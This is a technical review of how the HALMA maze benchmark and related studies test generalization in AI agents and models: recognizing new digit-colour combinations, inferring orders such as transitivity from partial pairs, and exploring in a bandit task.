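Few pairs are available to begin with. The three families of tests, and the more specific tests within them, are mutually exclusive, so a pair used in one can't be used in another. If an agent's experience and the tests already built cover all the available pairs, none are left for another test. This happened several times in the published results. An agent that combined memory with attention, a mechanism for relating the items on a panel to one another, has no score on two of the four affordance tests. One of the agents that worked from images has no score on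 the analogy test.

The small training set imitates how little a child needs to see, but it also has a practical purpose. An agent that had explored thousands of mazes might have seen every pair in every colour, leaving no new combinations for testing whether it generalizes.

The remaining pairs are probably not typical either. Large digits are rare in training, so the pairs an agent has not seen are likely to include them, and the agent may fail on such a pair only because it misread a digit.

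## Perceptual generalization: new images and new combinations of attributes

An agent that mistakes a 9 for a 4 has gone wrong before it compares anything. This can happen even if it met every digit and every colour in training, because a panel can be new in three other ways, which HALMA tests unevenly:

| What is new | Example | Where HALMA tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The image of a known digit | A 5 in a stranger's handwriting | No separate test, but part of every test that uses images |
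| The pairing of known attributes | A red 5 after only yellow 5s | Semantic test ST-2, though only loosely |
| The surroundings of a known pair | A 3 and a 5 beside a 4 and a 2, after appearing only beside a 1 and a 7 | Semantic test ST-1 |

For ST-1, Xie and colleagues describe a stretch of maze with a crossing three squares up, a wall five squares up, a wall four squares down and the goal two squares down. The panel shows the familiar 3 and 5 together with a 4 and a 2. This example is flawed because an agent could move two squares down and reach the goal without looking at the 3 or the 5. The test works only in mazes where the right move depends on the familiar pair.

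ST-2 shows a familiar pair in a new colour. This is a weaker test than the example in the table, because the rule requires only that the red 3 and the red 5 have never appeared in the same panel. The agent may have seen hundreds of red 5s with no red 3 nearby. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce on an agent that can move.

Both tests also measure how often the agent reaches the goal, not how often it reads a digit correctly. Every agent that worked from images scored zero on both, so the scores don't show whether misreading caused the failures or which digits the agents misread. A fixed collection of still images allows a stricter test, because an experimenter can delete every red 5 and keep every red 6.

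### Codes that keep attributes and objects apart

Many of these experiments use autoencoders, which consist of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the images don't need labels.

In a disentangled code, each attribute has its own place. Changing the colour of a digit changes one number and leaves the rest alone. The thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes the aim as preserving as much information about the data as possible while separating the factors that explain it. For a single coloured digit, the ideal code would be

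$$z = (z_{\text{colour}},\, z_{\text{digit}})$$

An encoder that has learned "red" from red 3s and "5" from yellow 5s only has to combine those two values to represent a red 5.

*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) compares generalizing to new combinations of attributes to imagining a pink elephant without having seen one. After its autoencoder was retrained on MNIST with certain combinations removed, such as narrow 0s or 7s with thick strokes, it could still reconstruct the missing kinds of digit.

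A HALMA panel shows several digits at once, so a code with one number for colour and one for digit could not record that the 3 is red and the 5 is green. Object-centred representations solve this by giving each object its own list of numbers, called a slot. The red 3 goes in one slot and the green 5 in another. Whatever a later part of the system learns about reading one slot applies to all of them.

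### Deleting combinations from the training images

The MNIST experiment didn't test less disentangled models, so it couldn't show that disentanglement caused the success. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained several autoencoders whose codes ranged from tangled to highly disentangled, and varied how much they withheld from training.

One of their datasets contains simple white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Splitting each attribute into three ranges gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. When the researchers withheld one combination, small ellipses at certain angles in one corner, every model could redraw the missing images. When they withheld all squares in the right half of the picture, whatever their size or rotation, every model failed, even though the models had seen squares on the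 left and other shapes on the right. Every model failed again on coloured objects when the researchers withheld one shape in half of the colours, which is very close to deleting every red 5.

The degree of disentanglement made no difference to either result. Even a decoder that received perfectly disentangled codes could not draw the missing squares. The kind of mistake did differ. Models with tangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while models with disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues conclude that the successes came from similarity to the training images and not from recombining attributes. With only one combination in 243 missing, there was always a similar training image to copy.

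A bad drawing could come from an error in either network, though, and an agent needs only the encoder because it never has to draw the panel. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined the codes that the encoders produced. The encoders misplaced withheld combinations, shifting them towards combinations from training. An encoder trained to output the true attribute values directly, without drawing anything, made the same errors.

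The models succeeded when the two attributes belonged to different parts of the picture, such as the colour of a floor and the colour of a wall. They failed when the attributes were an object's shape and its position or colour, which together determine the same pixels. In the coloured dataset, the models typically got the colour right but changed the shape. A digit and its ink colour also share pixels, so the red 5 is one of the hard cases, and the likely mistake is a clear red 3.

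The evidence on encoders is mixed. Tonnaer's thesis on a related family of autoencoders found that an encoder may handle unseen combinations well even when the decoder redraws them badly, so judging an encoder by the redrawn images can underestimate what it has learned. But when *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers to read shape and size directly from disentangled codes, accuracy on new combinations was often no better than guessing.

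Object-centred models have done better, at least at reconstructing images. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) repeated the test with coloured objects on a model that uses slots. Its error on the withheld combinations was 9.76, compared with 180.34 for an ordinary autoencoder. Reconstructions with an error below 20 tend to look the same as the original. They ran each test only once, because preliminary runs had shown little variation.

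Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested something closer to what an agent needs, which is answering questions about the picture. One of their three artificial worlds has 192 possible objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. They kept 20 per cent of the objects for the test and trained on the rest, or on about a half or a quarter of the rest to make the task harder. A second network then answered questions from the output of a standard image encoder, DINOv2, or from an object-centred version of it with seven slots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about pictures of withheld objects in that world:

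| Question-answering network | Image representation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Standard | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Small | Object-centred | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Larger | Standard | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Larger | Object-centred | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the second network was small. With a larger network, the standard encoder did better in the easy condition and the two were level in the hard one. The variety of objects in training mattered more than the type of representation, since scores in every row drop by more than 19 points from easy to hard.

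Kapl and colleagues also gave the second network the true properties of every object instead of an image. It answered almost perfectly about familiar objects, but its accuracy on withheld ones still fell notably as the training objects became less varied. Some errors on new combinations therefore arise after perception. An agent can receive the correct labels "red" and "5" and still act badly because the part that chooses moves has never received them together. HALMA's semantic tests are ambiguous in the same way when agents get symbolic input, because recognition is then guaranteed and only the combination of labels is new.

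Researchers still disagree about how much disentanglement contributes to recombination. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relationship as an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear.

### The SPACE experiment

Xie and colleagues' simpler image-based agents failed. They suspected that the agents' convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, did not separate the panel into objects with independent attributes. They therefore tried SPACE, an object-centred model that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020. SPACE learns without labels to find the objects in a picture, outline them and redraw them.

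The researchers first trained SPACE on all the panels from the training mazes. When they inspected its output on panels from new, randomly generated mazes, they found that it located and redrew the digits remarkably well. SPACE has 64 slots, each with 33 numbers that describe what is there and where. The researchers fed these slots to an attention network, which learned to choose the moves. For comparison, a second agent used a plain convolutional network in place of SPACE, followed by the same kind of attention network. Both agents played the easiest version of the game, with one basic action per move.

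| Measure (%) | Mazes | SPACE agent | Convolutional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-move ratio | Training | 83.55 | 89.71 |
| Valid-move ratio | Random split | 41.62 | 43.09 |
| Goal-reaching rate | Training | 16.33 | 58.33 |
| Goal-reaching rate | Random split | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Efficiency ratio | Training | 12.02 | 35.31 |
| Efficiency ratio | Random split | 2.66 | 8.33 |

The valid-move ratio is the share of the agent's moves that the environment allows, and the efficiency ratio is the oracle agent's number of moves divided by the agent's, averaged over trials. The SPACE agent scored lower on every measure, although the gap in valid moves on new mazes is smaller than the variation between test runs. Its goal-reaching rate was already poor on its training mazes, so new panels can't have been its main problem.

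To find the cause, Xie and colleagues examined the slots with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a code. They matched slots to digits by comparing the boxes that SPACE drew with the true ones, and kept only the best-matching slot for each digit, which left 8,932 slots. They trained the classifier on 70 per cent of these and tested it on the rest, repeating this for ten random splits. The classifier identified the colour 59.67 per cent of the time and the digit 50.56 per cent of the time.

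With eight colours and nine digits, both figures are well above chance, but they are very low for an agent that depends on the panel. If errors in colour and digit were independent, an agent with these accuracies would get both right for only about 30 per cent of digits. The digit figure may also overstate SPACE's performance, because small digits are so common. If the frequencies fall steadily between the training counts for 1 and 9, always answering "1" would be right nearly 40 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues balanced the classes when training the classifier, which should have discouraged this.

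The classifier did relatively well on red, orange, yellow and green, which show the distances to walls and crossings, and poorly on the four colours that show where the goal is. An agent that reads its codes in a similar way could often identify which moves were possible but not which way to go. That fits the SPACE agent's results on the training mazes, where most of its moves were valid but it seldom reached the goal.

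### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe computes a score for each category $k$ from the code $z$,

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

and picks the category with the highest score. The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ come from training on labelled examples. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose, because a powerful classifier might do the work of recognition itself, and its success would then say little about the code.

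High accuracy means that the code contains the attribute in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the attribute. Low accuracy may mean that the attribute is missing from the code or that it is present in a more complicated form. Suppose two numbers in the code have the same sign for every 3 and opposite signs for every 5, with all four sign patterns equally common. No weighted sum of the two numbers can reliably separate the 3s from the 5s, but a network that can multiply the two numbers will separate them every time.

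SPACE seems to be a case of this kind. Its decoder redrew 3s and 5s correctly, so the slots must have contained the difference between them. Xie and colleagues point out that the decoder is strongly nonlinear and could extract information that a linear classifier couldn't. However, the attention network that chose the moves is also nonlinear, so the probe alone doesn't prove that the agent couldn't read the digits. The agent had to learn to read them from rewards on 100 mazes, a far weaker training signal than labelled examples. A nonlinear probe would have helped to show how hard the information was to extract. The researchers also kept only one slot per digit, and some of the information may have been in the slots they discarded.

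Montero and colleagues tried both kinds of probe in their 2024 study. A simplified, single-slot version of their model could redraw familiar shapes at rotations it had never seen them in, but a linear classifier could not read the shape from the model's codes at all. A nonlinear classifier could, but it failed on the withheld combinations of shape and rotation unless its training included them.

Accurately reconstructing an image is weak evidence of perception because the training objective measures pixel differences. A photocopier can reproduce a 5 without having any category for 5s. An agent needs the category because its next move depends on whether the digit is a 3 or a 5, not on the slant of the strokes. The training objective weights slant and identity only by how many pixels each changes.

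The probe also did not directly test new combinations, because its training and test slots came from a random split. It showed that ordinary digits were hard to read from SPACE's codes, but not whether a red 5 would have been even harder to read if the training slots had included none.

### Simple images and current models

The strongest models of late 2026 learn from enormous collections of text and images, and a tester can't remove every red 5 from that data or even check whether it contains any. One alternative is to give a model several versions of the same easy task and see whether it solves them all, as in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). This benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58 per cent of the questions include an image. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or visual details. In one family,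 the model has to name the colours of particular letters in a sign, which requires matching colour to symbol much as a HALMA panel does.

Four people tried one question from each family without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept the family only if at least three of them got it right. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four answers drawn from those six are all correct, for all four questions in a family:

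$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$, and the division applies to each question. A single wrong answer among the 24 cuts a family's score from 1 to 1/3. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict score.

One language model attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second, working independently, attributed 72 per cent. The nine best models had strict scores of 62.4 to 90.2 per cent on the vision families and 83.3 to 98.3 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks. People, by contrast, did best on vision when tested on the candidate questions.

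Extra reasoning improved perception only slightly. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on the mathematical tasks but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on the vision tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, high effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects. This pattern would be expected if, as Xie and colleagues' ordering of the levels implies, later reasoning can't recover details that the model failed to extract from the image.

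Models also showed weak perception in other tests from 2026. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require looking at an image repeatedly, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent in July, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Newer models are much better at simple images. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.5 has a strict score of 51.7 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra has 92.4 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5, because Kelly and colleagues used it, along with other models, to find questions that models get wrong.

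Because of that selection, the error rates also don't describe everyday images. Some of the errors aren't failures of recognition in HALMA's sense. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model could recognize all the mugs and steam but still match them up wrongly or miscount.

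## Conceptual generalization: new cases of equality, order and transitivity

An agent that reads a 6 and an 8 correctly still has to know which is smaller. If it has seen the two digits together before, it can answer from memory. Conceptual generalization means judging pairs it has not seen together, and it is hard to test because an agent can often judge those pairs correctly without having grasped the relation.

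### Knowing a relation and knowing its instances

In mathematics, a relation on a set is a collection of ordered pairs. On the digits from 1 to 9, "less than" consists of 36 pairs, from (1, 2) to (8, 9). Those pairs obey certain axioms, and the axioms are what make the relation an order. For equality, Xie and colleagues list three:

- $a = a$ (reflexivity)
- if $a = b$, then $b = a$ (symmetry)
- if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$ (transitivity)

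Looser relations, such as "is as long as", satisfy the same axioms. That suits HALMA, where different sequences of actions can cover the same distance. For order, Xie and colleagues give axioms for "less than or equal to", and the strict version follows by leaving out the equal cases. Stated directly, the strict order on the numbers has these properties:

- $a < a$ is never true (irreflexivity)
- if $a < b$ and $b < c$, then $a < c$ (transitivity)
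- if $a \neq b$, then either $a < b$ or $b < a$ (totality)

An agent could store the pairs without any grasp of the axioms. If it had stored all 36, testing it on pairs of digits would not reveal this, because the difference shows only when some pairs are missing from its experience. An agent that understands the relation can use transitivity to derive the other 28 pairs from the eight neighbouring ones, 1 < 2 to 8 < 9, but an agent that only stores pairs must be given all 36.

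People can do more than fill gaps among familiar digits. Someone who hears that a zib weighs less than a dax, and a dax less than a wug, knows at once that a zib weighs less than a wug, even though the words are meaningless. That person treats transitivity as a rule that applies to any items. An agent might order all nine digits correctly without having such a rule.

### Four ways to learn that 3 is less than 5

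The affordance tests, which use pairs that the agent knows only through its own moves, come in four versions. In these examples, all of them lead to 3 < 5:

| Test | What the agent has experienced | What the test panel shows |
|---|---|---|
| AfT-1 | A red 5 became a red 3 after a move of 2 to the left | A red 3 and a red 5 |
| AfT-2 | A move of 2 + 3 upwards used up an orange 5, and a move of 3 upwards used up an orange 3 | An orange 3 and an orange 5 |
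| AfT-3 | An orange 5 became an orange 3 after a move of 2 upwards | A red 3 and a red 5 |
| AfT-4 | A move of 2 + 3 to the right used up a yellow 5, and a move of 3 downwards used up a green 3 | A red 3 and a red 5 |

In AfT-1, the inference depends on the link between order and addition:

$$a < b \iff b = a + p \ \text{ for some } p > 0$$

The move showed that 5 = 3 + 2, so 3 is less than 5. In AfT-2, no digit turns into another. The agent has learned that the 5 equals one move and the 3 equals another. The first move, 2 + 3, contains the second with two squares left over. To conclude that 3 < 5, the agent must substitute each digit for the move that used it up, which uses equality as well as order.

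The last two versions repeat these inferences across directions, so the agent must also recognize that a red 5 and an orange 5 have the same value. An agent that passes AfT-1 but fails AfT-3 may therefore be able to compare distances but not apply the comparison to a new colour.

In each case, the agent should stop at the crossing three squares away to read the hint. But an agent that always moves one square at a time will stop there without comparing any digits. In the maze where the oracle agent needed seven moves on its first trial, such an agent would need nine. It would always reach the goal, and its weakness would be clear only in the later trials, where the oracle agent merges its moves.

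### Judging 6 against 8

The analogy test returns to the quiz in which the teacher gives 3 < 4, 4 < 5, 3 < 5, 6 < 7 and 7 < 8 and asks how 6 compares with 8. The first three facts form a complete pattern, and replacing 3, 4 and 5 with 6, 7 and 8 gives 6 < 8. In a corridor with a crossing at six squares and a wall at eight, an agent that has made this inference can jump 3 + 3 squares and read the hint.

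The complete pattern matters because many relations are not transitive. Rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. An agent that has seen only 6 < 7 and 7 < 8 has no grounds for assuming that "less than" is transitive.

Psychologists found a flaw in tests of this form decades ago, and *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains it with an example of three girls. If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, Alice is always the taller one and Carol never is, so a child can pick Alice over Carol without considering Betty. In 1971, Bryant and Trabasso avoided this problem by training children on four pairs drawn from five rods, A to E, so they could test a pair that included neither end. B and D make a fair test because each is the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter rod in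 another.

The HALMA example has the same flaw. In the five facts above, the 6 is always the smaller digit and the 8 always the larger. A real training record contains more pairs, and the 6 will often have appeared as the larger digit beside a 1 or a 2. But the 8 can be the smaller digit only beside a 9, the rarest digit in the game.

### Passing with one score per item

Even B and D can be judged without a rule of transitivity. The learner only has to give each item a score and compare the scores. Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, prove that a very simple procedure can find such scores. When the learner hears that item $i$ comes before item $j$, it checks whether the score $r_j$ exceeds $r_i$ by more than a fixed margin. If not, it moves the two scores apart:

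$$r_j \leftarrow r_j + \eta, \qquad r_i \leftarrow r_i - \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. (Their version adjusts the connections of a single artificial neuron, which comes to the same thing when each item has its own input.)

Take five items whose true order is A < B < C < D < E, and show the learner only the four neighbouring pairs, in that order, again and again. With a step of 1 and a margin of one half, the scores develop like this:

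| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first round | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second round | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| After the third round | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first round, the learner trains on A < B and sets A to −1 and B to 1. It then trains on B < C, which lowers B to 0 and raises C to 1, and does the same for the remaining neighbouring pairs. After ten corrections, every neighbouring pair is in order and the scores stop changing. B's score is now −1 and D's is 1, so the learner judges B to be less than D, a pair it did not train on. It also gets the other five untrained pairs right.

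Counting rewards would not have been enough, since B and D are each the right answer in half of their training pairs. The corrections work because they carry information along the chain. Using scores guarantees transitivity without the learner representing it as a rule, because if $r_B < r_C$ and $r_C < r_D$, then $r_B < r_D$ for any numbers. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, more generally, models that represent a pair by adding up separate contributions from its two items automatically encode transitive relations.

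Most networks are not purely additive, because they also respond to particular combinations of items. Lippl and colleagues found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how a broad class of models behaves on these tests. A model at 0 has only a score for each item, while a model at 1 has only a lookup table, like the phrase book that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, and cannot judge B against D. Between these values, models with fixed representations can still generalize if training favours small weights. Networks that learned their own representations generalized poorly, even though learning representations helps on many other tasks. Some networks therefore fail these tests, and passing rules out a pure lookup table.

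Pigeons, crows, rats and monkeys also pass these tests. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that hens do too, and that reward-based associations alone could not explain the choices of some birds. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) repeatedly rewarded macaques for choosing F over G before teaching them a seven-item list, A to G. If the monkeys had been tallying rewards, F should have become a favourite and disrupted the rest of the list, but this did not happen. That is good evidence that the monkeys learned something about the list as a whole, though what they learned could still be a set of scores for the items. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, approach the task with least-squares estimation, the method people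 use to fit a straight line to data.

A 3D task from *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) makes the same test interactive. The agent sees pairs of coloured objects in scrambled order and has to pick the higher-valued one in each pair to continue. It then has to choose between the second object from each end of the chain, such as B and D in a chain of five. This final pair excludes the end objects, but an agent with good scores for each object would still pass.

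### Could HALMA's digits supply a score?

Xie and colleagues do not consider this possibility, so the following analysis is this report's own. If the steep decline in frequency from the digit 1 to the digit 9 is steady, each digit appears roughly 1.6 times as often as the next in HALMA's training mazes, so the 6 would appear about 400 times and the 8 about 160 times. An agent that treated the more familiar digit as the distance to the crossing would be right about all 36 pairs, including those it had never seen, even if it had learned nothing about numbers.

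A tally of how often each digit was the larger one would also do well. Suppose the agent has seen every pair equally often except 6 and 8, which it has never seen together. The 6 was larger in five of its seven other pairs and the 8 in six of seven, so the tally puts them in the right order. If the missing pair were neighbours, such as 6 and 7, the tally would give a tie. But the digits in an analogy pair always have at least one digit between them, so the tally would be enough for every analogy test, provided the rest of the record was complete.

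An agent could also learn a more legitimate score, the number of squares left before each digit disappears. As it walks towards a wall, it sees 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then nothing, so this score equals the number itself. The digits in HALMA stand for distances, and the game requires comparing distances, so it would be odd to call this a shortcut. A tester can't distinguish this agent from one that goes by familiarity, because both rank the digits identically. Retraining on mazes with many long corridors and few short ones, so that 8s outnumber 6s, would separate them. The agent that learned distances should be unaffected, while the one that goes by familiarity should start jumping past crossings.

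Xie and colleagues report a single result for each test, with no breakdown by digit pair, so we can't tell whether the HALMA agents used any of these scores. Even when given correct labels instead of images, the agents reached the goal in fewer than half of the analogy trials, so any ranking they had was either unreliable or poorly connected to their choice of moves.

### Rules applied to new attributes

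Another approach is to teach a model a relation on one attribute and test the model on the same relation in another. Raven's matrices, familiar from IQ tests, suit this approach. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, works out what governs each row, and picks the missing picture from up to eight candidates.

PGM, a dataset Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early attempt to test generalization with such puzzles. It has eight versions, each of which splits the puzzles differently between training and test. In one version, a combination such as "the size of the objects increases along the row" appears in the training set or the test set, but not both. Each version has 1.42 million puzzles, and most later researchers used RAVEN, a dataset with 70,000, and its revisions. One revision, I-RAVEN, removed a bias in RAVEN's answer choices.

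*A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) combines the smaller dataset with controlled splits. Four rules can govern an attribute in its puzzles. Constant keeps the value the same along the row. Progression raises or lowers it in even steps. Arithmetic derives the third value from the first two by an operation such as addition or subtraction. Distribute Three uses the same three values in each row but arranges them differently. These rules closely resemble HALMA's equality, order and addition.

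When colour is the held-out attribute, it is constant along every row in training, while size and shape can follow any rule. In the test, colour follows one of the other three rules. A model that has learned Progression as a relation, and not as a fact about sizes, should recognize it in colours. Of the ten such splits, or regimes, four hold out one attribute, three hold out two, and three restrict colour in training to a rule other than Constant.

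Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 models from the specialist literature, each on 42,000 puzzles per regime. The best on average was SCL, a small network with 0.6 million parameters. The table compares its accuracy on new puzzles that follow the training rules with its accuracy on puzzles where the held-out attribute follows a new rule:

| Restriction in training | Same rules (%) | New rules (%) |
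|---|---|---|
| None (I-RAVEN) | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| Position constant | 94.7 | 76.7 |
| Colour constant | 84.4 | 65.1 |
| Size constant | 94.0 | 65.6 |
| Shape constant | 95.9 | 49.5 |
| Colour and size constant | 94.2 | 40.8 |
| Colour and shape constant | 96.4 | 32.0 |
| Size and shape constant | 97.2 | 33.5 |
| Colour always Progression | 88.8 | 75.6 |
| Colour always Arithmetic | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| Colour always Distribute Three | 83.4 | 63.9 |

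With colour and shape both held out, no model did better than SCL's 32.0 per cent, and guessing among eight answers would give 12.5 per cent. A random split would not have revealed this problem, because the model scores very well on puzzles that follow the training rules. The position score overstates generalization, because in many layouts there is no room to move an object and the new rule changes nothing.

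The failures may also be partly perceptual. The models had seen all the colours and shapes, but when shape is constant along every row in training, a network only needs to detect whether two shapes match. It doesn't need to encode how a pentagon differs from a hexagon, and may lack that information when a test puzzle requires it. Supplying the true attributes in place of the pictures would show how much this missing information contributes to the failures. The results also come from small networks trained only on these puzzles, so they are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

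Same-different tests cover equality, while these puzzles cover a wider set of rules. The learner judges whether two new items match. A score can be enough here too. Any network that treats both images in the same way gives identical images identical scores, however strange the images are, so the learner only has to check whether the difference between the scores is zero. The test is harder when the two items look different but count as the same, like a 5 in two people's handwriting. HALMA's equalities are harder again, because they relate a picture of a digit to a sequence of moves.

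### Familiar rankings and stated premises

Large language models are trained on so much text about numbers that they hardly need to infer that 6 is less than 8. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on comparisons between neighbouring items. The transformers arranged the items along a line and could then compare distant ones. Singh found the same kind of line for digits and for sizes in a pretrained language model, and a ring for the months of the year. If such a model played HALMA, the analogy test would measure what it had learned about digits before it saw a maze.

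*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes comparing learned ranks from reasoning step by step through stated premises, and shows that distance between items in the order has opposite effects on the two. With learned ranks, distant items are easier to compare because their scores are further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. With step-by-step reasoning, distant items are harder to compare because there are more steps and so more chances to make a mistake.

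Russin and colleagues taught 40 people the order of seven items and then tested them twice. On the familiar items, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the order. On new items, with the relations between neighbours shown on screen, accuracy fell with distance and response times grew. Language models likewise did better on more distant pairs when they compared things such as the populations of countries from memory. When they had to compare the heights of invented people from premises in the prompt, 15 of 18 models did worse on more distant pairs. When allowed to reason in writing, 18 of 19 models needed more reasoning for more distant pairs.

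In one of the models, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also erased the direction in its internal representations that encodes rank. This made the model worse at comparing familiar items but did not impair its answers after reasoning. Disabling 32 of the components that read the premises impaired its answers after reasoning but not its comparisons of familiar items. So one system can have both abilities and rely largely on different parts for each, and a correct answer alone doesn't show which ability produced it. The direction of the distance effect is a clue that is easy to test for, and HALMA's testers could have done so by comparing results for the pair 6 and 8 with results for 2 and 8.

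### Controls that separate a relation from a ranking

A cycle is the simplest set of pairs that scores cannot represent. If A < B, B < C and C < A, the scores would have to satisfy $r_B - r_A > 0$, $r_C - r_B > 0$ and $r_A - r_C > 0$. These differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and a learner that uses only scores must get at least one training pair wrong. A lookup table can store all three pairs, but it fails on the pair B and D in the five-item chain.

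Using both tests catches each kind of learner on its own but not a mixture. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a model whose response to a pair is

$$f_{jk} = r_j - r_k + t_{jk}$$

where $t_{jk}$ is a memorized correction that applies only to pairs from training. Such a model can learn a cycle with its corrections and a chain with its scores. To put it under more strain, Cheng and Lippl designed a chain with an exception. Nine items rank from 1 (highest) to 9, except that item 6 beats item 4, so that 4, 5 and 6 form a loop. A sensible learner should keep the loop to itself and still judge that 3 beats 7. Strictly, this no longer follows by logic, because the relation as a whole isn't transitive, but it is a good bet. When Cheng and Lippl examined which poker hands tend to beat which, a relation that also contains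 loops, generalizing in this way usually gave the right answer.

The theory predicts that the exception will distort the scores around it, lowering those of items above the loop and raising those of items below it. If the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the model consistently ranks 7 above 3. Cheng and Lippl found the same error in small language models they had trained further on invented sports teams. The models did much better on comparisons between items on the same side of the loop. Testing with an ordinary chain would not have revealed these effects.

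Reordering the items is a different kind of control, because it changes only their ranks and leaves the relation transitive. Russin and colleagues gave people eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched reality for 49 people and followed a shuffled order for 50. Accuracy was lower in the shuffled group, and fell with distance. Language models showed the same interference, scoring higher when the premises agreed with a familiar real order than when they reversed it in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. More reasoning raised scores on the reversed premises in 98 of the 110 combinations. A learner that knew only the old ranks could not have improved in this way.

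Joining two lists tests how quickly a ranking can change. Suppose a learner knows A < B < C < D and, separately, E < F < G < H, and then hears once that D < E. A learner that understands the relation can conclude that B < F. A learner that corrects scores one pair at a time has adjusted only D and E, so B and F still have equal scores. The artificial networks in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* sometimes make a version of this mistake. When they have met one item only at the end of a list and another only at the start of the next, they can give the two items extreme scores in the wrong order, with high confidence.

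HALMA's digits cannot form a cycle, because distances in a corridor never do, but a tester could replace the nine digits with unfamiliar symbols. An agent that saw only neighbouring pairs would then have to work out how the symbols for 6 and 8 compare. A language model could receive those pairs as text, but a HALMA agent would have to find them by moving around, so a failure might mean only that it had explored badly.

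## Algorithmic generalization: exploring and planning in new configurations

An agent that reads every digit and compares every pair correctly can still do badly in a new maze. It may explore badly and never learn which turns lead to the goal, or it may plan badly and take a long route through a maze it already knows. Algorithmic generalization covers both skills, but some tests need only one. A chess player sees the whole board and only has to plan. A gambler facing unfamiliar slot machines mostly has to explore, because after finding the best machine the gambler only has to keep playing it.

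### A bandit with one informative arm

Xie and colleagues illustrate exploration with a bandit problem from *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). The agent has five pulls and eleven arms. One of the first ten arms is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. Arm 11 gives a tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that arm 2 is the target. The target changes at random between episodes, but arm 11 always identifies it.

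On the first pull, an ordinary arm pays (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 on average, and arm 11 pays only 0.55. An agent that cared only about its next reward would never pull arm 11. Over five pulls, though, arm 11 is much the best place to start:

| Strategy | Average total |
|---|---|
| Pull arm 11, then the target four times | 20.55 |
| Try one ordinary arm, then arm 11 if that arm wasn't the target | About 17.4 |
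| Try ordinary arms one by one, and stay with the target if it turns up | 11.00 |

The last strategy does so badly because half the time the agent never finds the target and ends up with 5. On the final pull, arm 11 becomes the worst choice because the agent has no pulls left in which to use the information.

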